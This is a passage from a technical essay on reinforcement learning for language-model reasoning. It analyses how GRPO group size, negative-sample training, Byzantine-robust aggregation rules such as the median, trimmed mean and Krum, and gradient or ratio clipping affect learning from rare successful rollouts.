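The first term is the probability that the rare type is absent. The other two remove the groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong, since those produce no update. With μ = 0.3 and τ = 0.01, the resulting probability is 41 per cent for a group of 2, 87 per cent for 8, 72 per cent for 32 and 28 per cent for 128. Groups of intermediate size most often reinforce the common solutions alone, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually contain the rare solution.

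The probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, so reinforcing common solutions can take probability away from rare ones. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes that probability became concentrated on a small part of the correct actions.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics with different group sizes. The untrained model rarely produced some correct responses, and the last column below shows how much less likely training made a fixed set of them. Higher numbers mean a larger drop in likelihood.

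| Method and group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Loss of likelihood on rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| GRPO, 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

With groups of 8, GRPO more than tripled single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@256 by 6.4 points compared with the untrained model. Likelihood also fell most at that group size.

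F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the fraction of correct responses and γ is usually 0.5. This barely changes the update from a lone success but shrinks the updates from easy problems. In a group of 16, advantages keep 97 per cent of their size when one response is correct and 25 per cent when 15 are. With groups of 8, F-GRPO brought pass@256 back to 70.3, about the level of the untrained model. Across nine combinations of model and training method, it raised average pass@256 on mathematics by 3.9 points without lowering pass@1.

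Much of that recovery may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to match F-GRPO's average update size, ordinary GRPO reached a pass@256 of 69.2, recovering 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO regained. The unlikeliness reward reached 69.1 in the same comparison. The direct benefit of shifting weight towards hard problems was therefore about one point at pass@256 and 0.8 points at pass@1.

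The effect was larger in a maze experiment. Across six group sizes, final pass@1 ranged from 65.6 to 75.8 with GRPO and from 74.4 to 93.6 with F-GRPO at γ = 0.5. Rare alternative solutions could not explain the difference, because each maze had only one path that counted as correct.

### Rare good trajectories in recorded data

Researchers had found a similar effect in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns only from a fixed record of past attempts. Most offline algorithms keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the record, because their predictions about unfamiliar actions are unreliable. In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) argued that staying close to the recorded behaviour holds a learner back when the record contains a few good attempts among mostly poor ones.

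They measured the opportunity for improvement by the positive-sided variance, which is the part of the variance that comes from returns above the average. For a 0-or-1 return, it equals p(1 − p)². Successes contribute the same amount to the expected gradient in the running example. It is largest at p = 1/3 and falls to zero when the record contains only failures or only successes.

Hong and colleagues sampled each recorded attempt with a probability proportional to exp(return/α), after rescaling returns to run from 0 to 1. If α were 0.2, the learner would draw a given success about 148 times as often as a given failure, and in a record with 1 per cent successes, successes would make up 60 per cent of the training sample. Hong and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on 62 datasets, using three offline algorithms and plain imitation. It significantly improved results on mixed datasets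 with sparse rewards and did at least as well as uniform sampling on ordinary ones.

The guarantee requires an environment without randomness. Otherwise, a high return may reflect luck, and the weighting would teach the policy to repeat actions that do not usually work.

### Training on failures alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) poses the most direct challenge to premise 2. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. One run used only correct responses, with a reward of +1, and another used only wrong ones, with a reward of −1.

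| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

A model that was never rewarded for correct responses came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 and beat it at pass@256. Giving correct responses a weight of 0.1 produced the best overall results, with 76.6 at pass@1 on MATH and 56.7 at pass@256 on the harder AIME 2025.

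The run trained only on correct responses and the run trained only on wrong ones have the same expected gradient, because the probabilities of correct and wrong responses sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The runs can differ only because each batch is a finite sample and the optimiser takes several clipped steps on it. Training on correct responses repeatedly reinforces the particular solutions in the sample, while training on wrong responses lowers the probability of the sampled tokens and raises that of the alternatives, with the largest increases for those that were already likely.

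How well training on failures works therefore depends on what the model already favours. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning mode switched off. Training on failures alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0 per cent, but the model had already scored 94.5 per cent with that mode on. Suppressing wrong responses was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

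The success rate in these experiments was also high. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63 per cent of MATH problems on a single attempt, and at p = 0.63 the formula 1 − p gives successes 37 per cent of the gradient and failures the other 63 per cent. The 6.1 per cent success rate on AIME 2025 does not affect this, because Zhu and colleagues used that competition only for testing. Their result is therefore good evidence at success rates of about one half and above, where it agrees with the calculation. However, accuracy declined after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, but not when successes kept a small weight.

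### Discarding prompts with no correct answer

Another objection is that GRPO does not work by amplifying rare successes, even though some rollouts matter more than others. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, started from plain REINFORCE with four responses per prompt and rewards of +1 and −1, then added parts of GRPO one at a time. On Llama-3.2-3B-instruct, removing prompts on which all four responses were wrong increased reward the most. Removing prompts on which all four were correct had little effect, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

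The version that drops both kinds of prompt is called Reinforce-Rej. With the Llama model, it averaged 28.5 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, against 28.4 for GRPO and 24.2 for plain REINFORCE. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Reinforce-Rej averaged 56.4, GRPO 56.3 and plain REINFORCE 53.9.

This finding supports premise 2 more than it contradicts it. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, training on a prompt with four wrong responses pushes the policy away from all four without showing it a better response. At p = 0.01, all four responses are wrong in 96 per cent of groups of four. Before training, the Llama model solved 26 per cent of problems on Math500, a subset of MATH, and averaged 13 per cent over the three benchmarks. Penalising failures was harmful at these lower success rates, whereas Zhu and colleagues found it useful with a model that solved most of its problems. The models and training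 data also differed, so the success rate may not be the only cause of the different results.

One result does not fit the explanation by Xiong and colleagues. Subtracting the group mean also sets the advantages of an all-wrong group to zero, but doing this without removing any prompts did not improve the reward. Zeroing those advantages therefore cannot fully explain the gain.

The objection is stronger on amplification. If dividing by the standard deviation brings almost no benefit, an advantage as large as √(G − 1) may be unnecessary for a lone success. But the experiment used groups of four, where that advantage is only 1.73, compared with 7.9 in a group of 64, so it hardly tested large amplification. Filtering out the success also changes training much more than omitting the division, because without the success the group produces no update.

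Xiong and colleagues also trained on correct responses alone, using a method they call RAFT++. It averaged 56.1 per cent with the Qwen model and 27.6 with the Llama model, close to GRPO in both cases. It learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations and then slowed as its responses became less varied. Training on successes alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and failures seem to have helped mainly by keeping the policy exploring.

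### Reranking what the model already favours

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) question whether reinforcement learning discovers anything from rare successes. They compared four pairs of Qwen models, each a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. They had the base model write solutions to 500 mathematics problems and recorded which token the trained model ranked highest at every position.

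The base and trained models disagreed at 1.0 to 4.1 per cent of positions. The trained model's choice had an average rank slightly above 2 in the base model's ordering, and it fell outside the base model's five most likely tokens at no more than 0.12 per cent of positions. The disagreements occurred mainly where the base model was uncertain. Akgül and colleagues conclude that training selects among options the model already has and does not teach new abilities.

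Their main test of causation replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and it reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models always chose their most likely token, so the replacements simply recreated the trained model's output. A more informative test used the trained model's choice only where the base model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. This matched the trained model on one of the four pairs, came close on another, and clearly improved on the base model in the other two.

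The reranking claim is about what training changes, while premise 2 is about which rollouts provide the information for that change. Akgül and colleagues also used their findings to build a training method that uses less compute and keeps only problems on which the base model produced both correct and wrong answers. If it drew 16 answers per problem, it would discard about 85 per cent of problems with a success rate of 1 in 100. The claim is therefore best supported where the base model already succeeds fairly often, and it has little bearing on problems where a sample contains no success.

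Reranking can also occur at low success rates, because the probabilities of individual decisions multiply. If a solution depends on four decisions with two plausible tokens each, and the right token is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3, the success rate is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. Training would only have to promote four second-choice tokens, but there are 16 possible combinations, and the rare successful rollout shows which one is right.

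## Medians, trimmed means and Krum when successes are rare

Premise 3 can be checked by hand for rules that select or reject contributions, and whether it holds depends mostly on how many rollouts each contribution averages. If each contribution comes from one or a few rollouts, these rules remove most rare successes even when every worker is honest. They remove fewer successes once most contributions average enough rollouts to contain several.

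### How the rules combine contributions

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine worker can make any fixed weighted sum of the contributions, including the plain average, equal any vector it chooses. Suppose 19 workers send the running example's true gradient, 0.0099, and one sends −10. The average is then −0.49, and the update makes success less likely.

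To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the K values it has received for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if K is even.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the average of the values left after the server removes the largest βK and the smallest βK. The trimming share β must be at least the contamination fraction, so the operator needs to know an upper limit on the number of bad workers, which the median doesn't require.

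Krum compares whole gradients. For each gradient, the server finds the K − f − 2 nearest others, where f is the number of Byzantine workers it must tolerate, and adds up the squared distances to them. The server uses the gradient with the lowest total as the update and discards the rest. Blanchard and colleagues count only near neighbours because colluding workers could exploit a sum over all distances. Some of them could send extreme gradients to shift the average, and another could send that shifted average, which would have the lowest total. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the gradients with the lowest totals.

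The geometric median is the point y that minimises the sum of distances to all contributions:

Σᵢ ‖y − xᵢ‖

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the contributions. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary median. Because the distances are not squared, moving a contribution further away in the same direction does not increase its influence. Minimizing the squared distances would give the plain average.

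To compute the geometric median-of-means in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), the server divides the gradients into k blocks, averages each block, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. When each worker sends an average over its own rollouts, a median over workers is already a median of means, with one block per worker.

These rules work well on the problems researchers designed them for. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits with 40 workers, and reversed the labels on 5 per cent of the workers, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. Plain averaging reached 76.8 per cent accuracy, down from 88.0 without bad workers. The median reached 87.2 and the trimmed mean 86.9. Each honest worker had about 1,500 images and used all of them for every gradient, so the honest gradients were similar.

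### What the rules return for skewed contributions

These rules all estimate a centre of the contributions. When the honest contributions are symmetric around one peak, this centre is also their mean, and a large sample estimates it closely. Skew makes the centre differ from the mean, and more data does not remove the difference.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) illustrates this with a power law whose density is 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. The distribution has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The table gives the value each rule approaches as the number of contributions grows, both for this distribution and for single rollouts in the running example.

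| Rule | Value it approaches | Power law | Running example, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | the mean | 1.50 | 0.0099 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | the median | 1.26 | 0.0001 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.05 | the mean of the middle 90% | 1.38 | 0.0001 |
| Krum, f = 20% of K | the centre of the tightest cluster with 80% of the values | 1.23 | 0.0001 |

For the power law, the errors are between 8 and 18 per cent. In the running example, every rule except the average returns the contribution of a failure, which is about a hundredth of the true gradient. Successes make up only 1 per cent of the rollouts, so the trimmed mean discards all of them when it removes the top 5 per cent.

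A common rule for rejecting outliers drops any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. A success's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is its GRPO advantage, √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of the group that succeeded. This exceeds 3 when q is below one tenth, so the rule drops a lone success in any group of more than ten. In a group of 64, it drops all the successes if there are six or fewer.

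With two actions, the median slows learning but does not stop it, because the gradients from failures still point in the right direction. Each update raises θ in proportion to p² instead of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. With small steps and an exact baseline, raising the success rate from 1 to 50 per cent takes about 47 times as many updates as with the plain average. Without a baseline, a failure contributes 0, so the median is 0 and the policy never changes.

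The policy that chooses among 100 equally likely answers also stops learning, even with a baseline. A failure adds 0.0001 to the logit of every answer except the one sampled, and subtracts 0.0099 from that one. A success adds 0.9801 to the right answer's logit and subtracts 0.0099 from each of the others. For any given answer, at least 98 per cent of the rollouts contribute +0.0001, so the coordinate-wise median raises all 100 logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The trimmed mean with β = 0.05 gives the same result in a large batch.

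### Workers that average several rollouts

In distributed training, the server usually receives one average from each worker. Suppose that 20 workers each run 10 rollouts of the two-action example. A worker has at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, so on average about 1.9 of the 20 do. A worker with s successes in B rollouts sends

0.0001 + 0.98 × s/B

which is 0.0001 with no success and 0.0981 with one success in ten.

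A trimmed mean with β = 0.1 removes the two largest and the two smallest of these averages. In about 70 per cent of rounds, at most two workers have a success. That 70 per cent includes the 13 per cent of rounds with no successes, and in the other 57 per cent the rule discards every success. Over all rounds, the trimmed mean averages 0.0029, about 30 per cent of the true gradient.

Adding workers makes this worse. With very many workers, the share with a success settles at 9.6 per cent, just below the 10 per cent that the rule removes from the top, and the trimmed mean falls towards 0.0001. The trimmed mean is higher with 20 workers only because chance sometimes produces three or more successful workers, and the rule removes only the top two.

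Krum loses more successes because workers without a success all send the same gradient. The distances between these gradients are zero, so whenever these workers outnumber the successful ones, one of them has the lowest total distance and Krum picks it. With f = 2, Krum would pick a successful worker in only about 1 round in 200,000. A MultiKrum that averages the 18 gradients with the lowest total distances loses every success in the same rounds as the trimmed mean.

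The median over workers can include a success only if at least half of the workers have one. A worker's B rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^B, so the condition is

(1 − p)^B ≤ 1/2, or B ≥ ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69/p

At p = 0.01 this gives 69 rollouts per worker, and at p = 0.001 it gives 693. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and all send low values, five eighths of the honest workers need a success, which raises the requirement at p = 0.01 to 98 rollouts per worker.

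Meeting the condition does not make the median accurate, as its value with many honest workers shows.

| Rollouts per worker | Workers with a success | Median | Share of the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 68 | 49.5% | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 69 | 50.02% | 0.0143 | 144% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.0099 | 100% |
| 167 | 81% | 0.0060 | 60% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0099 | 100% |

When B reaches 69 rollouts per worker, the median worker goes from no successes to one, and one success in 69 overstates the success rate. The estimated rate then falls as B grows, until the median worker has two successes. The median number of successes always differs from the mean by less than one, so the error stays below 0.98/B. Each worker needs about 1,000 rollouts, or ten successes, to keep the error under 10 per cent of the true gradient at every larger B.

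Real gradients have many components, and workers without a success do not send identical vectors. A lemma in Minsker's *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2015) extends the argument to this case. If at most a fraction a of the contributions lie further than r from some point, the geometric median lies within r × (1 − a)/√(1 − 2a) of that point. Suppose 18 of 20 workers have no success and their gradients all lie within r of their own average. The geometric median is then within 1.006r of that average, however large the other two gradients are. The median therefore loses most of the signal from the successes when the failed workers' gradients are close together compared with the size of a successful worker's gradient. If the failed workers' gradients differ widely, r is large and the median may lie much further from their average.

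### Failures without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues give two other counterexamples in which every worker is honest. In the simpler one, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The distribution's mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. A trimmed mean would come close to 0 because it removes equally many values from each side. This distribution is symmetric with two peaks, so skewness is not the only cause of failure.

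Their remaining example uses an imbalanced version of MNIST in which each digit class has half as many images as the one before. The first class makes up about 50 per cent of the data, the second 25 per cent, and the seventh 0.8 per cent, which is close to the success rate in the running example. Gradients from images of the same class are much more alike than gradients from different classes. When each worker sends the gradient of one image, most gradients come from the first two classes, so a rule that favours the centre selects from those classes.

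One experiment trained models with 16 workers, one image per worker per step, and no attackers. The images were shuffled before being divided among the workers, so no worker specialised in particular digits. After 800 steps, the models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum had reached about 75 per cent accuracy, which is the combined share of the first two classes. They had not learned even the third class, which made up an eighth of the images.

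Karimireddy and colleagues' own rule, centred clipping, shortens distant contributions instead of discarding them, and the imbalance did not affect it. The trimmed mean was also unaffected, but this is little evidence about trimming, because they set the trimming share equal to the share of Byzantine workers. That share was zero here, so the trimmed mean apparently removed nothing and was the same as the plain average.

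They prove that on some simple convex problems with bounded variance, ordinary distributed training converges to the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, however many workers there are and even when none of them is Byzantine. The power law shows how this can happen. Suppose a program adjusts a number w to minimise the average of (w − x)²/2, where x follows the power law. The gradient for one sample is w − x. The average gradient is zero at w = 1.5, the correct answer, but the median gradient is zero at w = 1.26, so a program that follows the median stops there.

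The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it does not cover every problem. It concerns stochastic optimisation in general, and the experiment is on image classification, so neither directly tests reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. The running example fails in a different way, because with two actions and a baseline the median still points towards success and the policy only learns more slowly. The 100-answer policy is closer to the theorem, since the median there leaves the policy unchanged although the true gradient is not zero.

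Karimireddy and colleagues consider these rules adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian, but advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks. In reinforcement learning with a low success rate, a small batch is imbalanced in the same sense, because nearly all of its rollouts are failures.

### Error bounds and their conditions

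Published guarantees for these rules contain the same limitation as a condition or an error term. For the median over K workers with B samples each, Yin and colleagues bound the error by a quantity that, for one parameter and without constants and logarithms, is

V × ( α/√B + 1/√(BK) + S/B )

V is the standard deviation of a single contribution, and S is its absolute skewness, which is skewness computed from absolute deviations. The first term comes from Byzantine workers and the second from ordinary sampling noise. The third is the error from using a median on skewed data. It does not depend on K, so only more samples per worker can reduce it.

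In the running example, V is 0.0975 and S is 9.85, so the skewness term is 0.96/B, close to the limit of 0.98/B that follows from counting successes. At 10 rollouts per worker, the term is about ten times the true gradient, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The theorem also requires 0.4748 × S/√B to be below one half, even without attackers and with a very large number of workers. The running example meets this precondition from 88 rollouts per worker, compared with the exact figure of 69. The two numbers are close because the precondition is also meant to ensure that a worker's average has a reasonable chance of falling on either side of the true mean.

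The skewness S of a 0-or-1 reward is roughly 1/√p when the success probability p is small, so it reaches about 32 at p = 0.001 and grows without limit as p falls. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls bounded skewness a strong assumption. If only the covariance is bounded, the error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with √α instead of α, where α is the corrupted fraction. At α = 0.01, √α is 0.1, ten times as large as α.

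The bound for the trimmed mean has no skewness term, but it requires the contributions' tails to be no heavier than an exponential's. The running example meets this requirement because its reward is bounded, but contributions with power-law tails would not. The bound contains a term proportional to β/√B, which also does not shrink as workers are added. This is consistent with the trimmed mean's fall towards 0.0001 when many workers run 10 rollouts each.

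The condition for Krum's original guarantee is harder to meet. Blanchard and colleagues require the standard deviation of a worker's gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on K and f, to be smaller than the length of the true gradient. For 20 workers and f = 2, the factor is 7.1. The running example needs about 4,900 rollouts per worker to meet the condition, because with fewer, each worker's average is too noisy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may work with fewer rollouts.

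Later analyses express Krum's error as a coefficient times the variation among honest contributions. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that this coefficient is at most 6 × (1 + f/(K − 2f)) for a slightly modified Krum. The bound is still 6 when there are no dishonest contributions (f = 0), so it allows some error even then. Jordan and colleagues' definition of robust aggregation allows no error in that case, because its limit is proportional to the contamination fraction. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, tighten the bounds for Krum and give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Their bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic conditions.

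A small gradient is the usual sign that a neural network has converged, but a policy that almost never succeeds also has a small gradient. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that if an aggregated gradient may be wrong by up to Δ, no algorithm can guarantee reaching a point where the true gradient is smaller than Δ/2. In the running example with 10 rollouts per worker, the median is wrong by 0.0098, while the true gradient is only 0.0099. The untrained policy therefore already meets a guarantee that training will reach a gradient of about Δ.

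### Larger blocks as a remedy

The main reply to the no-attacker results is that each worker averaged too few samples. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi accept this for workers that draw from the same data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020, since revised), they write that a larger batch easily overcomes the failure seen with one image per worker. Averages over more samples are less skewed and closer together, so their median approaches the true mean.

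For a 0-or-1 reward, the median of block means is accurate when most blocks contain close to the expected number of successes. At a success rate of p = 0.01, a block needs 69 rollouts for a 50 per cent chance of containing at least one success, and about 1,000 to keep the error reliably below 10 per cent of the gradient, not counting the noise from having few blocks.

Protection against attackers limits how large the blocks can be. One Byzantine worker can spoil the average of its whole block, so the server needs more than 2f blocks to keep a clean majority against f such workers. With 20 workers running 10 rollouts each, tolerating two Byzantine workers requires at least five blocks, each with four workers and 40 rollouts. Each block then has a 33 per cent chance of containing a success, and even without an attack, the median block contains one in only about 21 per cent of rounds. Tolerating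 one Byzantine worker requires three blocks of about 67 rollouts, which is still just below the threshold.

Minsker's bound gives a guarantee for the geometric median-of-means without any assumption about skewness. It requires only independent samples with finite variance. For n samples and a chosen failure probability δ, the method uses about 3.5 × ln(1/δ) blocks, and with probability at least 1 − δ its error is less than

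11 × √( σ² × ln(1.4/δ) / n )

where σ² is the variance of a single contribution, summed over all parameters. The proof first shows that each block average is probably close to the true mean. It then shows that the geometric median can be far from the mean only if many block averages are far from it too, which is very unlikely when the blocks are independent.

In the running example with δ = 0.05, the method uses 11 blocks. The bound falls below the true gradient at about 39,000 rollouts, or roughly 3,600 per block. For a single parameter, Minsker also derives a bound with the constant 4.4, which lowers the total to about 6,500. Both totals are for the worst case among distributions with the same variance, so the method may do well with fewer rollouts.

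The plain average needs less data in this example. Because its contributions cannot exceed 1, Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives the same guarantee from about 1,000 rollouts. Median-of-means still protects against corrupted blocks. With Minsker's choice of constants, a version of its bound holds even if up to about 32 per cent of the blocks contain arbitrary values.

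Garg and colleagues succeeded with eight blocks per batch on MuJoCo, where good outcomes were common, so their result fits the condition on block size.

Larger blocks do not help if the workers have different tasks. In the 2020 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained with 20 workers, none of them Byzantine, and compared spreading imbalanced MNIST data evenly across the workers with dividing the same kind of data so that workers held different digits.

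| Rule | Accuracy, evenly spread (%) | Accuracy, divided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 |

When the data was spread evenly across workers, the rules lost at most about one point. When it was divided by digit, they lost 9 to 18 points, because a larger batch from one worker still contains only that worker's digits. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server averages the updates of randomly chosen workers before applying the rule.

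The same division arises in reinforcement learning when each worker trains on its own set of problems. Suppose the policy can solve the problems of only 3 workers out of 20 and never succeeds on the rest. Under GRPO, a group of rollouts that all fail produces zero gradient, so the other 17 workers send zero gradients. The median over workers is then zero, no matter how many rollouts each worker runs.

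## Clipping large signals instead of removing them

In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, centred clipping preserved accuracy on imbalanced data where rules that discard contributions reduced it. Clipping may therefore limit outliers without discarding rare successes, though it could shrink a success to a small part of its original size. The effect depends on which quantity the training system clips.

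| Quantity clipped | When the limit binds | Effect on a rare success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward exceeds the limit | Keeps its direction, loses size |
| Advantage | Few responses in the group succeed | Keeps its direction, loses size |
| Gradient of one rollout | The gradient is longer than the limit | Keeps its direction, loses size |
| Gradient of a whole batch | The average is longer than the limit | Keeps its weight within the batch, but the batch loses size |
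| Probability ratio | The policy has already moved towards the success | Keeps its full size up to the limit, then contributes nothing |

### Rewards and advantages

Clipping a 0-or-1 reward has no effect unless the limit is below 1. A limit of 0.1 turns every success into 0.1, which reduces REINFORCE's gradient to a tenth of its size. GRPO's gradient doesn't change, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels any common factor.

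Reward clipping does more harm when successes differ in value. Suppose one route to a goal gives a reward of 10 in one attempt out of 20 and nothing otherwise, while another gives 0.3 every time. Clipping rewards at 1 reduces the first route's average from 0.5 to 0.05, so the learner comes to prefer the second route, which is worse. More data cannot correct this, because clipping has changed the task. Some risk-averse objectives, however, cap returns on purpose.

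A limit on GRPO's advantages takes effect only when successes or failures are rare in a group. A limit of 3 clips successes when fewer than a tenth of the responses are correct, and failures when more than nine tenths are. In a group of 16, it cuts a lone success's advantage from 3.87 to 3, and in the running example the group keeps 78 per cent of its update. A group of 64 with one success keeps 38 per cent. An engineer can also clip only one side. Garg and colleagues clipped only negative advantages, which leaves successes unchanged.

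Reducing the size of a rare success's signal may not matter much. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 responses per problem. They divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all, and all three versions performed similarly. Xiong and colleagues had found the same for groups of four. Without the division, a lone success among 16 responses counts 1.9 times as much as a success in an evenly split group, compared with 3.9 times under GRPO's formula. However, Khatri and colleagues validated on a random sample of the dataset, so they could have missed a loss confined to the hardest problems.

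### Gradients of single rollouts

A per-sample limit c shortens any gradient g that is longer than c and leaves its direction unchanged:

clip(g) = g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

With c = 0.1 in the running example, a success falls from 0.9801 to 0.1 and a failure stays at 0.0001. The average contribution becomes

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0011

This is about 11 per cent of the true gradient, which is 0.0099, and successes still supply 91 per cent of the clipped gradient. The median leaves only 1 per cent of the true gradient, so clipping is much better than removal here.

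A step size nine times as large would make up for this loss if the policy had only one problem to learn. With several problems, clipping shrinks some gradients more than others. Suppose a second problem has a success rate of one half, so that successes and failures each contribute 0.25. A limit of 0.25 leaves this problem's gradient unchanged but reduces the gradient for the problem with p = 0.01 to 26 per cent of its original size. A larger step size would speed up learning on both problems without restoring the balance between them.

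Clipping can also change the direction of the average gradient. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, study per-sample limits in private training, which stop any one person's data from having much influence. In one example, a program adjusts x to minimise the average of (x − a)²/2 over three data points, with a equal to −3, −3 and 9. The best x is the mean, 1, where the three gradients, 4, 4 and −8, cancel out. A limit of 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so the program moves away from the best x. It settles at −2.5, close to the two data points at −3.

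They also prove that if the noise is symmetric, the average clipped gradient still points in roughly the right direction, as long as small noise has some chance of occurring. Noise skewed towards the true gradient can even help, and a rare success is an extreme value in that direction. The running example does not meet their exact definition of favourable skew, because all of its small deviations lie on the other side. However, every contribution in the example is positive, so clipping cannot reverse the gradient's direction.

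Clipping can reverse the direction of an update only if the common contributions oppose the success. Suppose an easier problem pulls the same parameter the other way, so that 99 contributions out of 100 are −0.005 and one success contributes 0.98. The average is +0.0049. Clipping each contribution to a limit of 0.1 changes the average to −0.0040, and the update makes the success less likely.

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, give a general bound on this bias. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, training with clipped gradients reaches a point where the true gradient is about

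min(σ, σ²/c)

and on some problems it gets no closer, however small the steps. In the running example, σ is 0.0975, so a limit of 0.1 gives 0.095. The true gradient at p = 0.01 is already ten times smaller, so the bound does not guarantee any progress. Leaving constants aside, it becomes useful only when c is above 0.96, where a success loses almost nothing. Koloskova and colleagues also cite measurements from private training in which underrepresented classes had larger gradients, so a common limit shrinks those classes most.

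### Gradients of whole batches

Many systems, including Pan and colleagues' system, cap the gradient after averaging. The cap multiplies the whole vector by one number, so it preserves the gradient's direction and the weight of a success relative to the other rollouts in the batch.

Clipping still reduces the weight of rare successes over many batches. With 10 rollouts per batch in the running example, the batch's average update is 0.0001 without a success and 0.0981 with one. A limit of 0.05 roughly halves the update from the 9.6 per cent of batches that contain a success and leaves the others unchanged. The average update across batches falls to 0.0049, about 49 per cent of the true gradient. If the model is also learning other problems, the sum of the updates shifts towards those problems, even though each update keeps its direction.

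Larger batches mostly avoid this. With 100 rollouts, a success raises the average by only 0.0098, so a batch needs six successes to exceed the limit, which happens about once in 2,000 batches. If the limit is so low that it clips every batch, all updates have the same length, and a batch with a success counts no more than a batch without one.

### Probability ratios

Every probability ratio is 1 on the first update from a batch, so ratio clipping can be enabled but have no effect, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out. In later updates from the same batch, once the ratio for an action in a successful rollout passes 1 + ε, its term in the objective becomes constant and has no gradient. The action then drops out of the update, so ratio clipping behaves more like removal than shrinkage. It also does not strictly bound the policy, since gradients from other actions can push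 the ratio further.

A fixed limit restricts rare actions most. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient becomes zero. An action at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, and an action above 0.83 never reaches the limit, because no probability can exceed 1. In the running example, θ can rise by 0.18 at p = 0.01 and by 0.41 at p = 0.5. Even if every batch contained a success and pushed p to its limit, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches.

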